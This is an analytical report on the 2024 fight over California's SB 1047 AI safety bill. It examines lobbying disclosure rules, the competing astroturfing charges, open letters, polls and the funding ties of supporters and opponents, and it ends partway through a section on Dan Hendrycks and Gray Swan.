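# Lobbying disclosures and press investigations of the fight over California's SB 1047

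## The bill, the two camps and what California lobbyists must disclose

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters accused technology companies and investors of funding a campaign to protect their business interests and presenting it as a revolt by small developers. Opponents accused a few wealthy donors, worried about AI catastrophe, of paying to create the appearance of public demand for the bill. California requires lobbyists to report their spending every quarter, but these reports let outsiders check only some of these claims.

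In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Outside auditors would have checked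 compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have sued.

Open-source developers worried about their responsibility for a model after its release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that the bill's March 2024 version counted a model as hazardous even if its dangerous ability would appear only after outside experts had modified it. A developer who wanted to declare a model safe had to do so under penalty of perjury. Wiener later limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent over $10 million, and a large amount of computing, on fine-tuning (further training) a covered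 model. Below that level, the original developer still owed "reasonable care" over what others made of its model, so a company like Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, still had some exposure. Few other open-source developers could have spent $100 million on training, and most of them feared the bill's indirect effects. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's argument that people would hesitate to build on a model that a shutdown could disable.

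Lobbyists report by calendar quarter, so readers need the bill's dates to interpret the filings. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* gives the dates of the amended versions below.

| Quarter of 2024 | Progress of SB 1047 | Reports due |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Wiener introduces the bill (7 February) | 30 April |
| April–June | Senate Judiciary hearing (2 April); Senate passes it 32–1 (21 May); amendments (5 and 20 June) | 31 July |
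| July–September | Amendments (3 July, 19 and 22 August); Assembly passes it 48–16 (28 August); Senate agrees 30–9 (29 August); bill reaches the governor (9 September); veto (29 September) | 31 October |
| October–December | Deadline to override the veto passes (30 November) | 31 January 2025 |

Most of the fight took place in the July–September quarter. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the August amendments dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certificate made under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement to the Attorney General. The quarter closed one day after Newsom's veto, so nobody could look up a full account of that summer's lobbying before he decided.

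### Who stood where

Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they formally backed it and helped to write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Encode Justice is a youth-led group. Economic Security California Action had a different concern, complaining in its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. In April the committee listed 38 further supporters, including many AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as startups, small investors and an ironworkers' council. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill.

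The opponents on that April list were nine trade groups, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. The list included no AI companies, investors or open-source projects. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, and a coalition of the other associations wanted California to follow federal standards. By September, Kohler recounts, Google, Meta and OpenAI had come out against the bill, and critics were arguing that it would damage open model development. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, also campaigned against it. So did Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, and academics, including Andrew Ng and Li, who was reportedly building an AI startup at the time.

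Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not fit neatly on either list. The bill would have regulated the company. Anthropic first asked for amendments, some of which Wiener adopted, and then announced what Kohler calls "measured support", arguing that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. Because its position changed during the year, anyone adding up lobbying money for and against the bill has to decide where to count Anthropic's spending.

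### How the disclosure system works

The rules come from the Political Reform Act, which California voters passed in 1974. The Fair Political Practices Commission administers it. The Secretary of State collects the reports and publishes them in an online database, Cal-Access.

Paid contact with officials is what makes someone a lobbyist. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Filer* (2019), a chapter of its lobbying manual, sets the thresholds. An employee qualifies by spending at least a third of their paid time in a month communicating directly with state officials to influence legislation or regulation, and an outside contractor by earning $2,000 in a month for it. Pressing the governor to sign or veto a bill counts. From there the rules sort organisations into four kinds of filer:

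- A lobbyist employer has a lobbyist on its staff or a lobbying firm under contract. It reports its spending on Form 635.
- A lobbying firm works for clients. On Form 625 it reports what each client paid and which bills it lobbied on for that client.
- A lobbying coalition is a group of ten or more people or organisations that pool money to hire lobbyists. It files Form 635 and names each member and its contribution on an attachment. A standing trade association such as TechNet does not count as a coalition, and files as an ordinary employer.
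- A "$5,000 filer" has no lobbyist and no lobbying firm but spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions, for instance on advertisements that tell readers to call their legislator. It files Form 645 for that quarter.

More organizations must file lobbying reports than must register. Legalfina's *Section § 86100*, a plain-language guide to the statute, explains that an employer that only hires an outside firm need not register but must still file quarterly reports. Alliance for Justice (2023), an association of advocacy groups, advises nonprofits that money spent on rousing the public does not trigger registration either, but does count towards the $5,000 threshold.

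An employer's quarterly report starts with a list of the bills it "actively lobbied". Under the commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a bill belongs on the list only if the filer or its lobbying firm contacted an official about it, or if the filer directed such contact. A listing for SB 1047 is therefore decent evidence that the filer lobbied on the bill rather than just monitored it. The report then gives the quarter's totals for staff lobbyists' pay, payments to lobbying firms, meals and gifts for officials, and "other payments to influence". It lists political contributions of $100 or more separately. The manual's example is an imaginary health-care association that lobbied on five bills and one regulation and spent $116,556.96. Its report would not show how much it spent on each.

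Filers report advertising under "other payments", on an attachment called Form 640. A private filer must itemise each payee that received $2,500 or more in the quarter, giving the amount and a letter code for the main purpose. "A" stands for advertising and "P" for public affairs, which includes coalition building, social media messaging and "grassroots campaigns". A payment for more than one service can have a single code. In the manual's example, a $100,000 payment to an advertising firm is coded as advertising although $10,000 of it bought strategic advice. Smaller payments are reported as a lump sum.

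A company does not report its ordinary dues to a trade association, even when the association spends part of them on lobbying, but extra payments can appear in its reports. LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024), which draws on CalMatters' analysis of state data, says that Google's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed millions of dollars to two associations for public affairs. The advertisements those associations ran attacked two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism, rather than SB 1047, though Google also opposed SB 1047 and one of the associations was on the April list.

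### What the filings leave out

The Google case shows the most serious gap, which is that employers report a quarterly total and, as LAist notes, need not break it down by bill. A large company may lobby on dozens of bills at once, so its total is only an upper limit on its reportable spending on SB 1047, and the true figure could be a small fraction of that.

The reports also don't usually reveal which side a filer took. The legislature tried to fix this in 2022 with SB 459. According to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*, the law requires filers who buy issue advertisements to name the bill and their position on it, and those who spend $5,000 or more on such advertisements in a quarter to report within 72 hours. Anyone who hires a new lobbying firm for $5,000 or more in the last 60 days of a session must report within 48 hours. If these rules had been in force, the public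 could have followed much of the August 2024 campaign as it happened. But they take effect only a year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access. Lathan (2026), in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*, reports that the office has just postponed the launch again, from 16 November 2026 to 16 February. The new disclosures are therefore unlikely to begin before 2028. For SB 1047, researchers must find a filer's position in other sources, such as a committee's list of opponents or a public letter.

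The disclosures also leave out unpaid advocacy. An unpaid volunteer is not a lobbyist under the commission's rules, no matter how many legislators they call. A professor's open letter or a programmer's social media thread does not appear in Cal-Access. Some work by paid employees does not appear either. An employer counts an ordinary employee's pay only if that person spends at least a tenth of the month's working time on lobbying, so an engineer's pay for an afternoon spent arguing for or against the bill is not counted. A lobbying firm may also work for a client for free without adding the client to its registration, according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

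The disclosures also mostly omit donors, which matters at least as much for the bill's supporters as for its opponents. Form 635 records what an employer paid out, but it has no section for where the money came from unless the filer is a lobbying coalition. The form doesn't show a foundation's general grant to an AI safety group or a technology company's dues to a trade association, so a researcher has to trace both through other records.

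Even the disclosed figures get little checking. State law requires audits of a quarter of lobbying firms and employers every two years, but the California Franchise Tax Board, which performs them, acknowledged that it lacked the staff for its existing workload. Penalties can be small. An association that failed to disclose lobbying on time in two quarterly reports paid $251, according to the commission's *Second Quarter Update*.

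### Three questions inside the word "grassroots"

Each camp alleged astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that an interested party organised or paid for as if it were grassroots. People in a grassroots campaign act on their own views and initiative. (The state's forms use "grassroots" in almost the opposite sense, for public campaigns that a filer pays for.) The everyday meaning covers who paid, who organised, and whether the participants believed what they said, and a campaign can be grassroots in one of these respects but not in another.

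Suppose an investor drafts a letter against the bill and a startup founder signs it. The founder is unpaid and believes every word, but the letter was the investor's idea. Or suppose a trade group buys advertisements for an argument that academics were already making for free. Buying the advertisements does not make the academics the group's employees. Similar cases can arise among the bill's supporters. A student may be deeply worried about AI risk, while a foundation pays the rent of the group that sends her to Sacramento.

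Lobbying reports mainly show who paid, with the gaps described above. They help a little in identifying who organised the campaigns, because an itemised payment may name a public affairs firm, but the emails, shared wording and interviews that journalists gather are better evidence. The reports don't help in judging sincerity. The best clues to that are what people had said before the bill existed and how they reacted when Wiener changed it. Anthropic moved to support after he adopted some of its amendments, which suggests that its objections were sincere. An opponent who kept attacking a clause after its removal is harder to judge, since he may have been repeating someone else's talking points or may not have seen the new text.

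## The case that industry money and messaging drove the opposition

Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, gave the bill's supporters some of their best evidence ten weeks after the veto. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, quotes him telling a Fortune conference that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should be only one voice, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Casado may have been exaggerating his role, and he was talking about leadership rather than payments. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the opposition was a spontaneous revolt by small developers.

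According to the bill's supporters, a rich investment firm told startup founders that the bill could ruin or even jail them, and asked them to call their legislators. Supporters say academics and politicians with financial ties to the industry repeated the firm's claims. In their account, Newsom, who has friends and donors in the industry, then vetoed a bill that both houses had passed comfortably and most voters liked.

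Parts of this case are easy to establish because a16z acted in public. On 19 June 2024 it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which another partner, Anjney Midha, told people to read the bill, phone their Assembly member to ask for a no vote, and post on Twitter, where legislators would see it. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill that dozens of founders signed. Neither firm hid its role, so "astroturfing" fits only if someone passed the calls off as spontaneous. Meta and Google also wrote to lawmakers under their own names, in letters that The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes.

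### Garrison Lovely's reporting

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, assembled much of the case in four articles. He openly favoured the bill and accused a16z of lying and of running a "smear campaign". That doesn't make his facts wrong, but he is often quick to infer a company's motives from what it stood to gain.

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), published in The Nation in mid-August, compared AI companies' general calls for regulation with their positions on this bill. Lovely drew on public letters, press reports and interviews, including one with a Microsoft lobbyist who said the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. He found that no major AI company supported the bill at the time, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed it. Membership is weak evidence of a company's own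 view, since Anthropic later took a different position on the bill from TechNet. Lovely also noted that a16z, which said it was defending "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and Facebook. His conclusion that investors were protecting their material interests is a reasonable inference from these facts.

His article for The American Prospect, published as the Assembly voted in late August, contains his best original reporting. He obtained the full question from a California Chamber of Commerce poll, and he used data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, to add up donations to three members of Congress. He also wrote that a letter from those members echoed the language of industry lobbyists. The shared language could mean that a lobbyist supplied a draft, or that the members and lobbyists had read the same public arguments. The magazine later withdrew a suggestion that an a16z partner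 had seen the poll data early. Such early access would have been evidence of coordination.

Lovely made his broadest causal claim after the veto, in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, where he called the decision the result of an industry pressure campaign. He argued that companies mainly wanted to avoid liability, could not say so openly, and therefore attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. The campaign is well documented, but showing that it caused the veto would require knowing what Newsom would have done without it. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the veto surprised few people because Newsom had long been seen as an advocate of AI.

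Lovely added in The Guardian in October that an a16z partner had been the first to publish the congressional letter. This is better evidence of coordination than any donation, since it suggests that someone gave the partner the letter before its general release. It doesn't show who wrote the letter or whose idea it was.

Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte of Politico also reconstructed the veto that month, in "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". In a passage quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024), they wrote that the bill's defeat underscored "the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far". The passage supports the view that the opponents had power, but does not show whether they won through money, personal access or argument.

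### Did a16z mislead people about the bill?

Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, made this charge most directly in *Lies and deception*, an article written with Lovely. They mainly accuse a16z of falsely claiming that developers would have to prove their models harmless and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. They also object to the firm's statements about criminal penalties and startups. The firm did not respond to Hashim's request for comment, but it had already defended itself in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. The charge is much better supported for some of these claims than for others.

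Midha told founders in June that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. This was wrong. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. In its later letter, a16z (2024) quoted that definition and made a narrower complaint, that the bill never explained how much assurance short of certainty would be enough. That is a fair complaint about the drafting. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that checks four disputed claims against successive versions of the text, concludes that the error about proof probably helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

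Y Combinator wrongly warned in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a knowing lie, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. a16z was usually more careful and spoke of criminal liability "in some cases", which was literally true while the bill contained the perjury clause, although Midha also talked of founders risking "jail time". In its August letter, a16z argued that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about possible harms, and that fear of prosecution would deter even honest ones. Brookings replies that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win them even more rarely, but mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. Wiener removed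 the clause later in August.

By the time Midha gave the interview, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z argued that it would still affect startups because many AI startups had raised more than $100 million, the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, however cheaply, and rapid growth in computing would soon bring more companies over the threshold. But raising $100 million is not the same as spending it on training one model, and few people would consider a company that did so to be small. Brookings says that a16z's point about modified models misreads the bill's definition of a developer. Wiener had added the cost test partly so that falling computing prices would not bring small companies under the bill.

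Startups could still have suffered indirectly, as Representative Zoe Lofgren argued in an August letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published. Small companies use advanced models because bigger companies release them, Lofgren wrote, and a developer that faced liability for other people's misuse would stop releasing them. This argument doesn't depend on misreading the bill. Brookings accepts that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, since a determined user can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It adds that developers may already face similar liability under existing law.

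The accusation of lying is weakest on the shutdown rule. Hashim and Lovely, like Wiener, say the bill never required developers to be able to shut down models outside their control. According to Brookings, the 20 June amendment made the wording ambiguous. It applied the limit "controlled by a developer" to copies and modified versions but left the phrase "a covered model" without it. a16z pointed out this gap in its August letter, and Wiener closed it later that month by adding the missing words. Fei-Fei Li's claim in Fortune that the rule would "devastate the open-source community" was therefore an arguable reading of the text when she made it.

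Hashim also recalls that a16z told President Biden in 2023 that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work internally, a claim that Casado later retracted. This suggests carelessness at least, but neither it nor the errors about SB 1047 prove that the firm knew its statements were false. Hashim acknowledges that some critics, including the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, argued in good faith. A founder who phoned the Assembly because he feared prison sincerely opposed the bill, even if someone had misinformed him.

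### Investors, donations and members of Congress

Hashim argues that the false claims mattered more because respected people repeated them. Pelosi cited both Li's article and the congressional letter when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress in a letter explaining why Newsom should veto the bill.

Li's Fortune article did not mention that a16z had recently invested in World Labs, her billion-dollar AI company. Readers deserved to know, because Li and the firm shared an interest in the company's success. But the investment doesn't show that a16z gave her the argument. Investors often choose founders whose views they already share, and an academic who works with open models has her own reasons to worry about the bill's effect on them. A draft or an email from a16z, or signs that Li changed her mind after taking the money, would be much better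 evidence, but neither Lovely nor Hashim produces any.

The congressional letter went to Newsom on 15 August. The House Science Committee Democrats list eight signatories, all from California: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters and Lofgren. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it rare for members of Congress to tell a governor what to do with a state bill.

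Lovely calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors over their careers. Software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million. The combined $4.2 million was almost half of what the three had received from their 20 largest career contributors, and a smaller share of everything they raised. The total includes donations from the companies' employees, and all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live. Lovely did not compare these members with California Democrats who stayed out of the fight, so one can't tell whether the donations predict who signed.

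Lofgren organised the letter and, according to SiliconANGLE, personally lobbied lawmakers against the bill. Her daughter works on Google's legal team. Lofgren explained her opposition in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), saying that the federal government should write AI rules and base them on empirical data. Google would welcome that position, but many people with no link to Google also hold it.

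Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Pelosi came out against the bill next, on 16 August, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Lovely found from Pelosi's 2023 financial disclosure that her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson replied that Pelosi owns no stocks herself and has no part in the transactions. Lovely also mentions speculation that Pelosi wanted to improve her daughter Christine's chances against Wiener, a likely rival for Pelosi's seat in Congress, a motive that would have little to do with industry money.

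Newsom had personal ties to the tech industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) notes that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, and a16z had hired a lobbyist close to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, adds that the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and in Anthropic, which ended up cautiously in favour, so his portfolio alone does not explain his position. These ties show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not that he would have signed the bill without them.

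### What the polls measured

Supporters argued that the public supported the bill, so the opposition must have come from a narrow interest. Both sides paid for polls in 2024.

| Date | Who was polled | Who ran or paid for the poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Californians | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor | 77% support |
| July | Californians | AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | 59% support |
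| Early August | Californians | AI Policy Institute | 65% support |
| 9–12 August | Californians | California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
| Late August | Californians | AI Policy Institute | 70% support |
| September | Californians | A polling group sympathetic to the bill, with help from an opponent | 62% support |
| September | Voters nationally | YouGov, apparently for a group sympathetic to the bill | Nearly 80% support |

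The YouGov figure comes from Fortune (2024), and The American Prospect and The Guardian published the others. Lovely acknowledges that groups sympathetic to the bill commissioned or conducted all the favourable surveys he cites.

The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. The Chamber's question described a new state agency, tens of millions of dollars in possible fines for "small startup companies" and warnings that businesses would leave California. It mentioned neither the $100 million threshold nor any safety benefit. The Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The agency was still in the bill that week, but the suggestion that small startups would pay the fines was misleading. The AI Policy Institute's opening question in late August described safety tests, and liability for developers who had failed to take precautions before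 a catastrophe. That was closer to the bill's text, but it mentioned no costs. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the Chamber's question was badly biased and the institute's much fairer.

Support differed by 37 points between two polls taken in the same month, so many respondents probably had no firm opinion until they heard the question. The 62% figure deserves the most weight because an opponent of the bill helped test the arguments against it. Given that figure, a "massive public outcry" against SB 1047 is hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence on whether the opposition was grassroots, since a few thousand developers could sincerely fight a popular bill and barely show up in a statewide sample.

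### Industry campaigns after 2024

People who believe that money drove the opposition can also point to the 2025 campaign by the a16z-backed American Innovators Network against the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill in New York. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements and at least $57,000 on Facebook. Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Such letters let an organised campaign reach officials in the names of ordinary residents, which is close to what SB 1047's supporters had alleged in California.

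SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, left out the earlier bill's most disputed part, liability for catastrophic harm. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the AI industry still lobbied against the new bill and adjusted its complaints to fit the text. This is more telling than a spending total because it suggests the industry objected to more than liability.

By 2026 the sums were far larger. Sludge (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), claimed to have $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, also ties a16z to Leading the Future and describes a separate Meta super PAC for California races. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the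 heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Think Big, a committee linked to Leading the Future, spent $118,350 in one week against Alex Bores, the New York politician who wrote the RAISE Act.

This spending shows that AI companies and their investors will pay heavily to influence regulation. It isn't evidence of who paid for or organised the opposition to SB 1047, because the money went to different campaigns after the bill had failed. The fight over SB 1047 may have persuaded companies to spend more on politics. Anthropic, which had come to view the bill favourably in 2024, was also funding a super PAC by 2026.

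## The case that opposition was broad and the bill's backers were the funded campaign

By the end of August 2024, more than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed SB 1047, over three times as many as had supported it, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Some opponents thought the accusation of astroturfing fitted the bill's supporters better. Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, argued that almost everybody with a stake in AI except effective altruists opposed the bill. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of it prioritises catastrophic risk from AI.

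In the opponents' account, AI safety groups that depended on a few rich donors reached Wiener first and wrote a bill for him. Most people who build, study or invest in AI had never thought to watch the California legislature. When they finally read the bill, professors, startup founders, large companies and senior Democrats all objected, and Wiener dismissed them as the "loudest voices".

### What a list of 150 names can show

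The opponents included AI companies, trade groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, but Pluribus News does not give the number of each. Two earlier lists by legislative staff named everyone on both sides. The April list had 9 opponents, all trade groups, and 41 supporters. By 18 June, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, there were 19 opponents and 39 supporters, plus two organisations on each side that wanted amendments. Nearly all the opponents were still trade or business groups, and none was an AI developer, a venture capital firm or an open-source project.

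Well over 100 opponents joined the list in about ten weeks, while a16z and Y Combinator were campaigning. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had activated a network of AI companies and produced an outsized opposition. Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group that opposed the bill, argues instead in his newsletter, From the New World, that academics and companies had little reason to deal with legislators until this bill appeared.

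The timing partly supports Chau. *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 7 June 2024) reported that AI entrepreneurs were already stepping up their efforts to stop the bill. That was twelve days before a16z published Midha's appeal to phone the Assembly. The firm may have been working against the bill in private by then, but its best-known public appeal came after founders had started to object.

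Counting the names on a list of opponents doesn't measure how many people opposed the bill or how independent they were. The opponents listed in June included the California Land Title Association, the Flasher Barricade Association and a group for fuel sellers and convenience stores, none of which had an obvious stake in frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition, so one letter could add many names. Google could count twice, once under its own name and once through TechNet. A letter from 140 founders might count as one opponent or as 140, depending on how the staff recorded it.

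The supporters' list had similar weaknesses. It included student clubs, a marketing agency and many small AI safety groups, some of which shared a funder. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of such groups, including some funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By number of names alone, support was broader than opposition until at least June.

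### Who organised the open letters

The main letters are more informative than the total, because their organisers are known. These include the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, and the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors.

| Date in 2024 | Organiser | Who signed or spoke | Known financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI Alliance | The alliance, for its members | Meta could have had to follow the bill's rules for future Llama models |
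| 21 June | Y Combinator | More than 140 startup founders | The founders run AI startups, and Y Combinator invests in startups |
| Early August | Academic researchers | Researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford | None found for the group |
| 6 August | National Venture Capital Association | The association, for investors and the startups they fund | Its members invest in AI startups |
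| 28 August | Chamber of Progress | Eight trade, business and policy groups | Chamber of Progress has corporate partners, and several others represent businesses; none found for Context Fund |

Y Combinator explicitly called its opposition "grassroots". *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Dustin Gardiner and Lara Korte, 2024) quotes the firm's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, saying that the letter "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". Founders who sign that quickly probably do care, but an investor with a policy staff and an existing network can also collect signatures in two days, especially for a letter that falsely warns of jail.

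Trade groups had begun opposing the bill much earlier. In a letter of 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would force developers to guard against "speculative fiction". But it praised CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. By August the legislature had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. The letter asking for a veto, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, cited this as another reason to reject the bill.

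Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) called the eight signatories a "diverse coalition". They were Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The letter also uses Context Fund, which had published a critical analysis of the bill, as a source. Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, but a group that depends on companies for support can know roughly what they want without giving them a vote.

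Some business opponents were not open to compromise. On 23 August, the day after Wiener's last amendments, CalChamber told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The coalition still wanted national rules instead, so its objections to particular clauses did not decide its vote recommendation.

The academics who opposed the bill are the opponents' best evidence of independence. CalChamber (2024) publicised the letter from the University of California researchers and their colleagues on 9 August, and Caltech researchers also wrote against the bill. Like Li, academics who work with open models had their own reasons to object. Some academics consult for technology companies or take research money from them, and a tie may exist even where none is known. Ball claims that "hundreds" of academics called the bill unworkable,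 but he doesn't separate those with ties from those without.

Open-source organisations objected too, in a milder tone than a16z. In IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, a Mozilla representative said Mozilla agreed that AI should be safe but thought openness had historically helped to make it so. Mozilla raised its concerns jointly with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Two of the three have relevant financial ties. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Still, all three had promoted open software or open models for years before Wiener wrote the bill, so it is hard to believe that someone had to supply them with the argument. The AI Alliance also complained of "undue burdens" on open-source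 development, but Meta was one of its founders, so the Alliance's complaint is much weaker evidence of what independent developers thought.

Trade groups made use of independent critics. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, on the same page as a16z and TechNet. The quotation shows that the trade group found Howard useful, but not whether anyone had paid or recruited him.

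### The charge against the bill's supporters

Opponents aimed most of their criticism at the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Ball wrote that the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a large grantmaker with ties to effective altruism, by the time Wiener turned to it for help. In July, Pirate Wires (2024), the online magazine that published Ball's article, had already put the total at around $10 million. Neither article itemises the grants. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported a grant of $5.2 million made in late 2022, which is about half the total.

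Open Philanthropy made that grant more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it was not paying for a campaign for this bill. The grant did help build an organisation with the staff and expertise to advise a senator when he asked. That supports the opponents' more modest claim that the safety movement had professional advocates before its critics did.

Ball and Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the July article, both said that the centre or its lobbying arm had effectively drafted the bill. Gorrell relied partly on a podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel. Calvin said that Wiener had announced in 2023 that he intended to write a bill, and then asked the co-sponsors to help flesh it out. He said the Action Fund provided "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Calvin had a reason to play down his group's role, but he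 was describing what California co-sponsors normally do. Wiener also rewrote the bill in the summer of 2024 in response to companies, including Anthropic. The evidence shows that the Action Fund had a large influence on the text, but not that Wiener was its mouthpiece.

Ball traces the relationship back to housing. Wiener has long championed laws that make homes easier to build, and Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups with the same aim. California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, had received $500,000. These grants show that Wiener and the grantmaker knew and liked some of the same people. Ball's inference is similar to the one Lovely drew from donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, but weaker, because the money went to a nonprofit rather than to Wiener's campaigns.

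Chau gives a much larger figure, writing that the AI safety movement had "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it" from Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That figure covers the whole movement, including research and work in other places, so it is not comparable with what companies spent to lobby on one state bill.

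### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing the security of AI models. The company announced its public launch in mid-July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047. Gorrell argued that he could profit from the market that the bill's testing and audit rules would create.

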